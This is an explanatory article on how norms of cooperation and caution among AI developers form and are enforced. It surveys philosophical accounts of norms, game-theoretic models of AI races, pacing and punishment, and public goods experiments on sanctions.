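# Norms of cooperation and caution in AI research: how they form, how they are enforced and whether they work

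## What research norms are and why AI developers race

Norms of cooperation and caution in AI research are shared expectations about when researchers and companies should help one another, and when they should test, wait, hold something back or stop. Some are about cooperation, such as when a company shares a safety method with its rivals and expects them to do the same. Others are about caution, such as the expectation that a developer will look for dangerous abilities in a model before releasing it. Most have no legal force. These norms matter because frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, compete to be first, and safety work takes time and money that a rival could spend on moving faster. Biologists faced a similar problem at the Asilomar conference of 1975, and calls in 2026 for AI developers to slow down together have made the problem a practical one for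 AI.

### Norms, laws, morals and habits

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, defines a norm by people's expectations as well as their behavior. For her, a rule is a norm in a group when enough members know the rule, know which situations it covers, and prefer to follow it under certain conditions. They must expect enough of the others to follow it and believe that enough of the others think they should follow it too. Some people also need to think that somebody might punish them if they don't.

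This separates norms from laws, moral convictions and habits. Laws are written down and carry formal penalties, whereas someone who breaks a norm faces gossip, open criticism or exclusion. Moral convictions do not depend on what other people do, so a researcher who would refuse to build a weapon even if every colleague agreed to build it is not following a norm. Habits do not depend on expectations, since people brush their teeth whether or not the neighbors do. What people do can differ sharply from both their moral convictions and the law. Bicchieri imagines a society where many people personally condemn bribery and the law forbids it, yet bribery is widespread and tolerated. Knowing that someone there condemns corruption would be little help in predicting whether that person would bribe an official when given the chance.

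A norm can also exist while few people follow it, because Bicchieri counts everyone who *would* comply if their expectations were met. For example, the head of an AI laboratory might be willing to delay a release if rivals delayed theirs, but release on schedule because he or she expects that they won't. This person could act differently after learning more about the rivals, without any change in values. Beliefs about what others would do may also be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) recounts a study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but the landlords guessed that only half of other landlords would be. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance.

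Some philosophers, unlike Bicchieri, define norms by accountability, so that a norm's main function is to entitle people to praise and blame one another. The two accounts mostly have the same implications for AI, but Bicchieri's has the advantage of being testable, because researchers can ask developers what they expect of each other, change those expectations, and see whether the developers' conduct changes.

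### The race as a collective action problem

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all listed OpenAI, one of the competitors, as their affiliation, explain how competition could push AI companies into taking more risk than they want. Suppose one company moves staff and money from safety testing to development. This improves its chance of finishing first at its rivals' expense, so they cut their own testing to recover their position. The companies end up in roughly the same relative positions, but with riskier systems. This is a collective action problem, because all the companies would gain if they all cooperated, but each is tempted not to. In the extreme case, they keep cutting safety testing until even the winner barely benefits from winning.

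"Cooperating" here means keeping up an acceptable level of safety work. Companies that do so can go on competing over everything else.

The argument holds only if coming first brings a substantial advantage. The usual sources of this advantage, according to Askell and colleagues, are patents and secrets, customers who find it costly to switch, and early control of scarce hardware, data and talent. Talent, at least, does look scarce. Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs, startups, new data show* (August 2026) described a relatively small group of people with the experience to train frontier models, whose work can determine how quickly a laboratory improves. Latecomers also have advantages, because they can build on the leader's research and enter a market that they understand better. Askell and colleagues grant that these may outweigh the benefits of being first, and present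 their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic cases.

Drug companies also gain a lot from reaching the market early. According to the same paper, regulators, courts and customers penalize unsafe products, which keeps the companies from sacrificing safety to get there first. These pressures looked weaker for AI in 2019 because buyers could not easily judge how safe a system was, much of the harm could fall on people who never bought it, and there was little regulation aimed at AI.

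The problem's difficulty depends on the payoffs. The table shows one company's payoff for each combination of its own choice and its rival's. The numbers for the prisoner's dilemma come from Bicchieri. The assurance game (also called a stag hunt) uses the same numbers except for one, which was chosen here for illustration.

| This company | Its rival | Symbol | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
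|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | *a* | 3 | 3 |
| Careful | Cuts corners | *b* | 0 | 0 |
| Cuts corners | Careful | *c* | 4 | 2 |
| Cuts corners | Cuts corners | *d* | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a company scores one point more by cutting corners whatever its rival does (4 against 3 if the rival is careful, 1 against 0 if it isn't), so even a company that is certain its rival will be careful does better by cutting corners. In the assurance game, a company that expects its rival to be careful does best by being careful too, and cuts corners only if it fears that the rival will.

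Askell and colleagues put this in terms of *p*, the probability a company assigns to its rival cooperating. The company should be careful if

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*.

In an assurance game, where *a* exceeds *c* and *d* exceeds *b*, this rearranges to *p* > (*d* − *b*) / [(*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*)]. With the numbers in the table, the threshold is one half, so a company expects to do better by being careful only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful too. With the prisoner's dilemma numbers, no value of *p* is high enough.

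In Bicchieri's account, someone who has adopted a norm of cooperation no longer ranks the outcomes by money alone. They rank mutual cooperation first, mutual defection second, cheating a cooperative partner third and being cheated last. A norm can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into something like an assurance game, but only for people who expect others to comply. Anyone who stops expecting this goes back to playing the prisoner's dilemma.

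Whether AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game is unsettled, and Askell and colleagues leave the question open. The answer depends on *c*, what a company gains by skipping precautions that its rival takes. Two near-equal leaders would probably face a high *c*, since saving a little time could change who wins. If rivals can respond to cheating by cheating in the next round, however, cheating today is worth less, and a repeated prisoner's dilemma can come to resemble an assurance game. Very rapid AI progress would weaken that effect by leaving few rounds in which to retaliate.

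### Five factors and four strategies

Askell and colleagues propose five factors that make cooperation more likely, each corresponding to a term in the inequality. The AI examples below draw partly on their paper and partly on OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary that takes most of its own examples from other industries.

- High trust (a larger *p*). A developer that publishes how much it spends on safety gives rivals some reason to think that it will do its part.
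- Shared upside (a larger *a*). If makers of medical AI systems all tested them for bias to a common standard, hospitals would have more reason to buy from any of them.
- Low exposure (a smaller loss at *b*). OpenAI pledged in 2018 to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. A careful leader that believed the pledge would have less to fear from taking its time.
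- Low advantage (a smaller *c*). Microsoft called for regulation that would oblige every company to invest in reducing the risks of facial recognition, which would take away the savings from leaving the safeguards out.
- Shared downside (a smaller *d*). A disaster caused by one company's driving software could turn the public against all self-driving cars, so no maker would want a market in which everyone skimps on testing.

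Which factors can help depends on the game. In the assurance game above, raising *a* or lowering *c* by one point cuts the threshold from a half to a third, as does raising *b* or lowering *d* by half a point. In the prisoner's dilemma, changing *b* and *d* cannot bring both companies to be careful, because each would still get 4 instead of 3 by cheating a careful rival. Only a higher reward for joint care or a lower reward for cheating can do that. This suggests that confidence-building between companies will do little where the gain from cheating is large, and that outside penalties matter most there.

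The paper derives four strategies from these factors. The first is to correct mistaken beliefs, for instance that safety risks are negligible or that rivals' interests conflict more than they do. The second is for companies to work together on shared research and engineering problems. The third is for them to open more of their development to outside oversight. The fourth is for companies or others to reward high safety standards and criticize or penalize low ones. In its summary of the paper, OpenAI suggests joint work on formally verifying what AI systems can do and on countermeasures against the misuse of synthetic media.

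All of this is reasoning about incentives, with no data on how AI companies behave. The paper acknowledges some of the model's omissions: cooperation comes in degrees, a company may underinvest in safety because it failed to foresee the consequences rather than because it decided to defect, and rivals may be unable to tell whether a company is keeping an agreement. The last omission is serious because the theory relies so heavily on trust. The paper also mostly assumes that companies care only about profit, and warns that this assumption can be self-fulfilling, because a company that believes its rivals are purely selfish has no reason to cooperate with them.

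### Who the researchers are

Norms belong to groups, and AI researchers are only loosely a group. *Safe Artificial Intelligence May Start with Collaboration* (Conn, 2017) quotes Patrick Lin, a professor at California Polytechnic State University, as saying that "there is no AI community", only programmers, engineers, roboticists and data scientists with no common identity. AI researchers also work for different kinds of institution, and those that publish most of the research no longer build most of the leading systems.

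Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes 68.1% of 2024 publications with known author affiliations to universities and 11.5% to industry. But industry produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models from 2025, and universities produced one. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95. The research group Epoch AI picks the notable models by hand, so the list is not a complete count.

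Researchers also moved. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) followed 150,000 computer scientists and found a major shift toward top technology firms between 2005 and 2020. They also compared researchers who had papers accepted at a leading AI conference with similar researchers who had papers rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top firm within one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* describes a similar change in American AI research, from a system centered on universities to one increasingly dominated by large established firms.

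This can both weaken and support norms. Universities have long-standing customs of open publication and mutual criticism, which journals and conferences can enforce by rejecting papers. A company that does not need to publish can ignore them. But researchers whose skills are scarce can bargain with employers. Shahar Avin, of a Cambridge research center on existential risk, told Conn in 2017 that demand for their skills let AI researchers make strong demands, including about openness and the choice of projects. The competition for talent that Fortune described suggests that the most sought-after researchers could still do so in 2026, but they are few, and the same competition raises the pay for work that speeds up AI development.

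### How norms start and who enforces them

The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, who studied norms among governments, divide the life of a norm into three stages. In the first, advocates working from some organization persuade a few important governments. If enough governments join, the norm reaches a tipping point and spreads rapidly, as others follow to look legitimate, fit in or be well thought of. In the last stage, compliance becomes a habit and people stop debating the norm. Women's suffrage followed this course. It took from 1848 to 1930 for twenty countries to adopt it, and some 48 more did in the next twenty years. Many norms never get that far. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that tipping rarely happens before a third of states have joined, and that it also matters which states join, since some are essential to the norm's purpose.

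The one-third figure probably does not carry over to an industry with a handful of leading companies, almost all of them essential. The treaties against land mines and cluster munitions are a more hopeful precedent. They set off quick cascades although the United States, Russia and China opposed them, and Petrova argues that great-power opposition can even help a new norm take off. But a government that gives up land mines can make its own territory safer whatever Russia does, while an AI company that slows down benefits much less if the leader carries on.

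The 2017 Asilomar AI conference, organized by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, is an early example of the first stage. It produced 23 principles. The one on race avoidance calls on development teams to "actively cooperate to avoid corner cutting on safety standards", and the one on research culture calls for cooperation, trust and transparency among researchers and developers. The psychologist Joshua Greene told Conn that the principles were not legally binding and were meant to get people committed "before anyone has a strong incentive to do otherwise", though it may already have been late for that. In *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017), the computer scientist Susan Craw said she expected the race-avoidance principle to be quite difficult to police, except by people accepting it. In Bicchieri's terms, a public declaration can show researchers what their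 peers think they should do, but it gives them much less reason to expect that their peers will do it.

Advocates also have to choose how to influence AI researchers. Seth Baum (2017), in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, distinguishes extrinsic measures, which constrain or reward researchers from outside, from intrinsic ones, which lead them to want safe and beneficial designs. Rules and funding conditions are extrinsic. Intrinsic measures include cultivating norms, choosing messengers whom researchers respect, and attaching stigma to harmful work. The two interact because researchers react to outside pressure. Laws that require owners to clean up after their dogs succeed with almost no enforcement, while some people believe that a ban on flag burning would lead to more of it, as a protest. Baum took these examples from other fields because there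 was little research on AI developers. They make it plausible that a clumsy rule could backfire in AI, but they don't show how likely that is.

Norms can be enforced in several ways. Peers can criticize or shun a colleague who breaks a norm. Journals and conferences can reject papers, and funders can refuse grants. Employers can write a norm into company policy and discipline or dismiss staff who ignore it. Insiders can disclose what a company has kept quiet. Law is the last resort, and experience in other industries suggests that self-regulation needs it. Askell and colleagues report that the American nuclear industry's self-inspection body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's equivalent, possibly because it has the backing of a government regulator that can impose meaningful sanctions.

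## Mathematical models of racing, restraint and punishment

A payoff table with two companies and two choices shows why trust matters, but it leaves out most of what an AI developer has to decide, including how much care to take, how fast to go, and what to do after learning that a rival has cheated. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have built models that include these decisions. None of the models uses data on how AI companies behave, so they are best read as arguments whose premises are all stated. They reach different conclusions on some practical questions, such as whether rivals should know more about one another, because their premises differ.

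### A race decided in one move

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability *s*, where *s* is the winning team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

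The number μ sets how much capability matters in the race. When μ is large, teams differ so much in ability that skipping precautions helps them little, but when it is small, skipping precautions can decide the race. A second number, the enmity *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*. With *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and with *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success no better than a disaster.

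Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when research groups knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. A win is worth *s* to the team, and a loss to an equally careful rival is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so winning instead of losing is worth *se*. The expected gain is ε*se*/μ.
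- In the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The expected loss is ε/*n*.

Teams go on cutting safety until the gain equals the loss, which gives

*s* = μ / (*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, so the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose one fifth, and the risk is 80%. If two teams halve their enmity to 0.5, they choose complete safety and the risk falls to zero. In this model, OpenAI's pledge to help a careful rival would work by lowering *e*.

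Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Weight μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
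| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Risk is lowest in every row when teams have no information about capabilities, and Armstrong and colleagues find that this holds generally. The case of two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 2 shows why. Without information, both teams choose complete safety. A team that knows only its own capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/2, because a weak team expects to lose and so risks little by cutting corners. The better of two capabilities between 0 and 2 averages 4/3, so the winner's safety averages 2/3 and the risk is 1/3. When both teams know both capabilities, the leader's lead limits how safe it can be, so its safety level equals the gap between the two capabilities, up to 1. Because narrow gaps are common, the risk rises to 5/12.

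Adding teams usually increases the risk, but it can reduce it when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. A larger field then makes the winner less likely to be a weak team that took large risks. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 4, for instance, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five. Armstrong and colleagues still generally favor merging teams, because splitting them up would help only in special conditions and only if the new teams did not know each other's capabilities.

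### Two companies that can watch each other

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose only once, but real developers can watch each other and change their minds, which makes promises, suspicion and retaliation possible. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would restrain each other without a government forcing them to.

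Each firm sets its development speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or for how well institutions have prepared, rises at a steady speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, there is a hazard (a chance per unit of time) of a disaster that ends all profits for both firms. This hazard stays the same or rises as capability moves further above the threshold. A pause does not end the danger at once, because a system above the threshold stays dangerous until the threshold catches up. A firm's profits rise with its own capability at a rate α and fall with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

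In this model, pacing means advancing at exactly the speed of the threshold. Whether the firms pace depends on what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard, a single number that summarizes how dangerous it would be for both firms to race from the threshold onward.

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- Between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
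- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, for example, the boundaries lie at 0.5 and 1.

When the hazard is low, each firm earns more if both race forever than if both pace forever, even after allowing for the disaster. The firms therefore have no collective action problem between themselves, and an agreement that served only their interests would not slow them down. Their interests conflict with those of everyone else who would suffer from a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh count the disaster only as lost profit, and they note that firms would pace in more cases if they took some of society's losses into account. Norms that change what developers care about would matter more here than norms that only reassure developers about each other.

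In the middle range, the firms play a richer version of the previous section's assurance game. Both prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a hazard of 0.9 and one firm slightly ahead. If the leader slows down until its rival catches up and the rival never slows, the leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it had kept racing. The difference is under 2%, but it is enough to make the leader race. If the rival will also slow down once it has drawn level, the leader does better to wait. Under broader assumptions about profits, and with a limit on how high the hazard can go, Fudenberg and Koh prove that permanent pacing is possible exactly when each firm prefers it to mutual racing. Pacing is supported by a crude sanction, under which both firms race from then on if either ever departs from the agreed speed.

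When the hazard is high, a firm gains by holding back for a while even if its rival always races, because the brief period of safety is worth more than the lost lead.

Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain because it narrows the growth advantage of racing. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example lowers the boundaries to 0.1 and 0.2. But if capabilities are already far past the threshold, the leader would lose too much growth and spend too long in danger while waiting for safety to catch up, so it keeps racing even where pacing would have been stable from a better starting point. Firms could therefore break an agreement that they would have kept if they had made it earlier.

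### Hidden progress and slow news

AI companies use models internally before they release them, so rivals see a company's progress only after a delay. Fudenberg and Koh include this delay in their model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing gains ground at a rate of 1 − *g* until its rival notices, and it keeps that lead even if the rival retaliates. When the hazard is low, firms do not pace, however short the delay. When it is high, they can pace however long the delay is. At hazards in between, if the hazard never rises high enough to deter racing by itself, firms can pace only if the delay is no longer than a certain maximum.

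That limit can be quite sensitive to the danger. In the example above with a constant hazard, their formula gives a limit of about 0.61 abstract units of time at a hazard of 0.9, and about 0.09, roughly a seventh as long, at a hazard of 0.6. Firms that believe the technology is less dangerous therefore need to see each other's progress sooner. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's, could shorten the delay. They name the evaluation group METR as an example.

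In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can only race or stop, and cannot restart once they stop. In their model, the danger comes from advancing the technology, not from using what already exists, so it disappears when both firms stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the level at which it would no longer want to advance even if its rival stood still. A firm can safely stop there because it knows that its rival will see this and stop too. Competition still does some harm, because that level can be well beyond where a monopolist would stop.

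If news that a firm has stopped takes a random time to reach its rival, the firm that stops first loses ground in the meantime, and the danger continues because the rival is still advancing. If news is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. In one of the paper's numerical examples, this equilibrium requires an average delay of more than 15 units of time, although racing firms would expect a disaster after about one unit. So even very poor monitoring can suffice, provided each firm is sure the other would respond sensibly.

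Doubt about the rival is more damaging. Fudenberg and Koh allow for the possibility that the other firm is a type that will never stop, whatever it sees. When trust is low, meaning that each firm thinks the other is likely enough to be this type, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may stop at once or race forever. With high trust, two sensible firms are unlikely to race forever, and this becomes less likely as trust increases.

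Better monitoring does not always help here. Firms can both stop at an agreed moment, or one can stop first and the other can follow. Faster news of whether a rival has stopped makes it safer to stop first. But it also makes it safer to break an agreement to stop together, because a firm can race on briefly and stop only after confirming that its rival has done so. In the numerical example, suppose each firm sees about an 8% chance that the other is the sensible type. If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average, stopping together is an equilibrium. If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3 units, both firms race until disaster. Below 0.56 units, stopping first becomes worthwhile. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore destroy an agreement that rested on a little trust, which is a reason to prefer very prompt monitoring to moderately faster monitoring.

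### Why information is dangerous in one model and useful in others

In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams learn how able they are and then make a single choice. Nobody can see a rival cut corners and respond, so that knowledge only helps a team judge when a gamble is worth taking. Fudenberg and Koh point out that questions of observability don't arise in this model because it is static. In the two newer models, firms learn what their rival is doing while they can still change course. A firm can therefore slow down in the hope that its rival will notice and follow, and it must expect retaliation if it cheats.

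The results are compatible, but the two kinds of information are hard to separate in practice. Rivals who read a report on a company's unreleased models would learn both whether it was keeping to an agreed pace and how close they were to overtaking it. The first probably matters more if the companies have an agreement, but without one, news that two laboratories are nearly level could make both hurry. An evaluator could preserve much of the benefit and avoid some of the harm by confirming that a company was keeping to the agreement without publishing how good its models were.

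### How much a common speed limit could change

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the gap between racing and coordination. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on capability research. Finishing early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Delay gives safety knowledge time to accumulate, which reduces the danger.

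Each lab weighs the hazard that one more month of delay would remove against a hurdle. If a common rule slows all the labs together, nobody loses ground and the hurdle is only the monthly discount rate *r*, which Gan sets at 0.25%. A lab that chooses for itself faces a much higher hurdle:

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

*N* is the number of labs. The first term is three times *r* because each lab counts only a third of the hazard it creates. In the second term, κ measures how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. If κ is 7.5% a month and π is one half, the hurdle is 8.25%, which is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

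| Arrangement among three labs | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| They race | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds them all | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule may add no more than 12 months | 30 months | 47% |

The inputs are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and then chose κ to make that the equilibrium. The model therefore shows what a common rule would achieve if labs raced at this speed and racing were this dangerous, but it does not establish that either is true. When Gan sets the racing risk at 25% instead, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%. The 69 months should also be read with caution, because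 they correspond to labs nearly halting capability research, with only 0.06% of their computing power spent on it. The labs in the model also lose only about 3% a year by waiting, and their calculations leave out revenue from customers.

One lab acting alone reduces the risk much less. If it adopts the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction that would result if all three labs were bound to that pace. The gain for the world is not trivial, but by Gan's formula for the contest, the lab's chance of winning the prize would fall from one in three to about 1%.

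Gan applies the model to the White House accord of September 2026, in which six AI and chip companies agreed to safety controls and audits but not to a speed limit. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab can still choose its research share and gains as much as before from going faster. The audits could make development safer at a given speed. If they led every lab to raise its safety work from 5% to 25% of computing power, the labs would race harder, raising their research share from 50% to 75%, but the probability of catastrophe would still fall to about 54%. Under a common rule, the same safety share would bring it to about 4%. Audits of that strength would therefore reduce the risk slightly more than one lab's near-halt, and far less than a speed limit.

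This conclusion depends partly on Gan's assumption that labs choose a research share once and keep it, so none of them can respond to what an audit reveals. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, inspection helps because a firm that sees its rival holding back can hold back too. If audits let companies verify each other's pace, the audits could make a later speed agreement possible, even if they slowed no one on their own. But the accord does not require the companies to publish the audit results, which limits its use for this purpose.

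Gan also describes an unusual way out of the race, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, each would bear the full hazard of its own research, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, labs publish with a delay and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Any of these would bring back part of the race.

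### Imitation, punishment and reward

All these models assume that developers work out their best move. In evolutionary game theory, developers imitate one another instead. A model might have a hundred developers who race in pairs, each following a simple rule such as "always take precautions" or "never take precautions". From time to time, one developer compares its results with another's. The better the other has done, the more likely the first is to copy its rule. Occasionally a developer tries a different rule at random. The modeler then calculates how much of the time the population follows each rule in the long run. This is a natural way to study norms, because people often adopt a practice after seeing it work for somebody else.

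*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applies this method to a race in which developers who skip precautions work *s* times as fast but run a risk *p* of a disaster in which they lose everything they have gained. When a large prize is within reach soon, the model has two thresholds for *p*. If everybody cuts corners, they finish *s* times sooner but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − *p*, so developers do better on average if all are careful whenever *p* > 1 − 1/*s*. But a developer who cuts corners against a careful rival takes the whole prize, so careful rules spread by imitation only when *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

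If cutting corners makes development 1.5 times as fast, the risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, the danger alone is enough to keep developers careful. Below 33%, cutting corners spreads and also gives developers the highest average payoff. Between the two, all developers would gain from being careful, but imitation leads them to cut corners. Han and colleagues argue that regulation improves the outcome only in this middle range.

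In a short race, a developer who starts out careful and then copies the rival's last move does no better than one who is always careful, because a single large prize outweighs anything gained or lost along the way. When the prize is so distant that profits along the way matter more, careful strategies do much better. This supports the earlier point that very rapid AI progress would weaken retaliation as a deterrent.

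In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) then let careful developers punish careless ones. Punishment slows both the offender and the punisher. In real life it might consist of reporting misconduct to the authorities or the media, or refusing to collaborate. In the range where care is best but does not spread, punishment usually reduces unsafe development, and it can do so even when the punisher loses as much speed as the offender. If it is severe enough to stop both of them, it favors careful developers over careless ones throughout that range. In ordinary social dilemmas, by contrast, punishment promotes cooperation only if the punisher loses much less than the punished.

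When the risk is low, however, powerful punishment that burdens the punisher little suppresses fast development that would have left developers better off on average. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. Rewards, in which one careful developer helps another to speed up, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff, never hold back fast development in the low-risk range. But rewards are generally weaker. They work better than punishment only when they are substantial and give the recipient much more speed than they take from the giver, and developers who accept help without giving any always do better than those who give it. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice while the level of risk is unknown, and that sanctions are better once it is clear that the risk is high.

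How far the warning about over-regulation applies to AI depends on who bears the harm. "Better off on average" refers to the developers in the race. Han and colleagues extended the 2019 model to disasters that also hurt rival developers and obtained similar results, but neither version counts harm to people outside the race. When developers work 1.5 times as fast, going ahead despite a 30% chance of disaster is the better choice in the model. That may be reasonable for a product that could fail and ruin its maker, but not for a system that could kill people who never bought it. For such systems, the range in which punishment does harm would be much smaller.

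### Small groups and voluntary commitments

*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) examines how well AI ethics guidelines can work when nobody is willing to punish violations. In its model, 100 researchers work in groups, such as laboratories or university departments. Each researcher gives something up by following a guideline, but everyone in a group risks a loss unless enough members follow it. Researchers copy those who do better, as in the models of Han and colleagues.

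Cooperation is most likely when it requires little sacrifice, when people think that failure is likely and would do serious harm, and when groups are small. Group size matters because one person's choice decides the outcome more often in a small group. Suppose half the population cooperates and each group needs at least half its members to do so. One person's choice is then decisive about 38% of the time in a group of 5 and about 18% of the time in a group of 20. The more often a person's choice is decisive, the more they can sacrifice to cooperate and still benefit. LaCroix and Mohseni recommend aiming guidelines at individual laboratories and professional bodies before seeking worldwide agreement, proposing a few modest rules at a time, and letting people choose whether to join, so that those inclined to cooperate can find each other.

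This advice is sound for norms whose benefits stay within the group, such as careful record-keeping in a laboratory. It applies poorly to racing, because in the model a group that cooperates is safe whatever other groups do, while a company that takes every precaution can still be harmed by a disaster that a rival causes.

A voluntary commitment with a penalty for breaking it would lie between guidelines without sanctions and punishment for all unsafe developers. Han and colleagues left incentives for keeping agreements to later work, so this comparison is inferred from separate results. The penalty would probably suppress less harmless innovation than punishing all unsafe developers, because those who believe their work carries little risk need not sign. It would probably also give signatories a firmer reason to expect others to comply than the Asilomar principles did. In Gan's model, a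 promise to slow down collapses without a penalty or similar backing, because each lab would gain by speeding up again.

The scheme's weakness is that a developer can refuse to sign. It then faces no penalty for breach and still gains from everyone else's restraint. A commitment could work against such a developer only if the signatories offered members something valuable, such as shared safety research, or withheld something from outsiders. The scheme therefore seems better suited to an assurance game than to a prisoner's dilemma.

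### What the models take for granted

These results depend on the enmity between companies, the weight of capability, the effective hazard and the value of a head start, and nobody has measured any of them. Without those measurements, the models cannot show whether pacing is impossible, fragile or almost automatic for AI developers. Most of the models also assume that developers agree about how great the danger is. In reality, a company that thinks disaster is unlikely may race while its rivals see strong reasons to stop, even if all of them are rational.

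Some conclusions of Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* reverse if the danger persists after development stops. In the main version of the model, stopping removes the danger, so firms stop sooner when the technology is more dangerous. In the version where the danger persists, firms hold back in response to how fast the risk is growing, and a higher level of background risk makes them race for longer because they have less of a future to protect. Which version fits AI depends on whether the main danger comes from training new systems or from having powerful ones in use, and experts could reasonably disagree about that.

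The models also treat each company as a single player with fixed preferences. They leave out employees who refuse an assignment, executives who care about their standing among their peers, and people who keep a promise because breaking it would be wrong. Norms appear only as expectations about others' behavior and as penalties. If developers have these other motives, the models probably understate how much cooperation is possible. But the models also leave out spite, overconfidence and honest misreading of a rival's intentions, which would make cooperation harder. Experiments with human players, who have these motives and make these mistakes, can test which effect is stronger.

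## Experiments and role-play on how groups keep or break norms

In a public goods game, players decide how much of their own money to give to a project that benefits the whole group. It is a prisoner's dilemma with more players and with degrees of cooperation. Economists have run many such games for real money, and people often behave better in them than purely selfish players would, but sometimes worse.

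### Paying to punish

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, put 112 students into anonymous groups of four. Each student received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to give to a common project. Each token they gave paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so the giver lost 0.6 tokens while the group gained 0.6 in total. The students played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it, and earned about $34 on average, including $12.50 for turning up.

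In the punishment version, players saw what each member had given and could then pay to reduce anyone's earnings. One punishment point cost one token and took away 10% of the target's earnings for the round, while ten points cost 30 tokens and took away all of them. A player who cared only about money would never punish in the last round, or in groups that the experimenters reshuffled after every round, because any improvement in the offender's behavior would benefit someone else.

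People punished anyway, and the further a player's contribution fell below the others' average, the more they punished that player. In groups that stayed together, the average contribution in the last round was 18.2 tokens with punishment and 3.2 without. In reshuffled groups, the averages were 12.3 and 1.9. Contributions also jumped as soon as the experimenters introduced punishment and dropped as soon as they removed it, which suggests that the threat of punishment caused much of the difference.

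Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment to anger at free riders. The models of racing leave this motive out. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, for example, a firm holds back because cheating would cost it money later. If people will also give something up to punish cheating that no longer affects them, cooperation can survive where the models predict it will fail.

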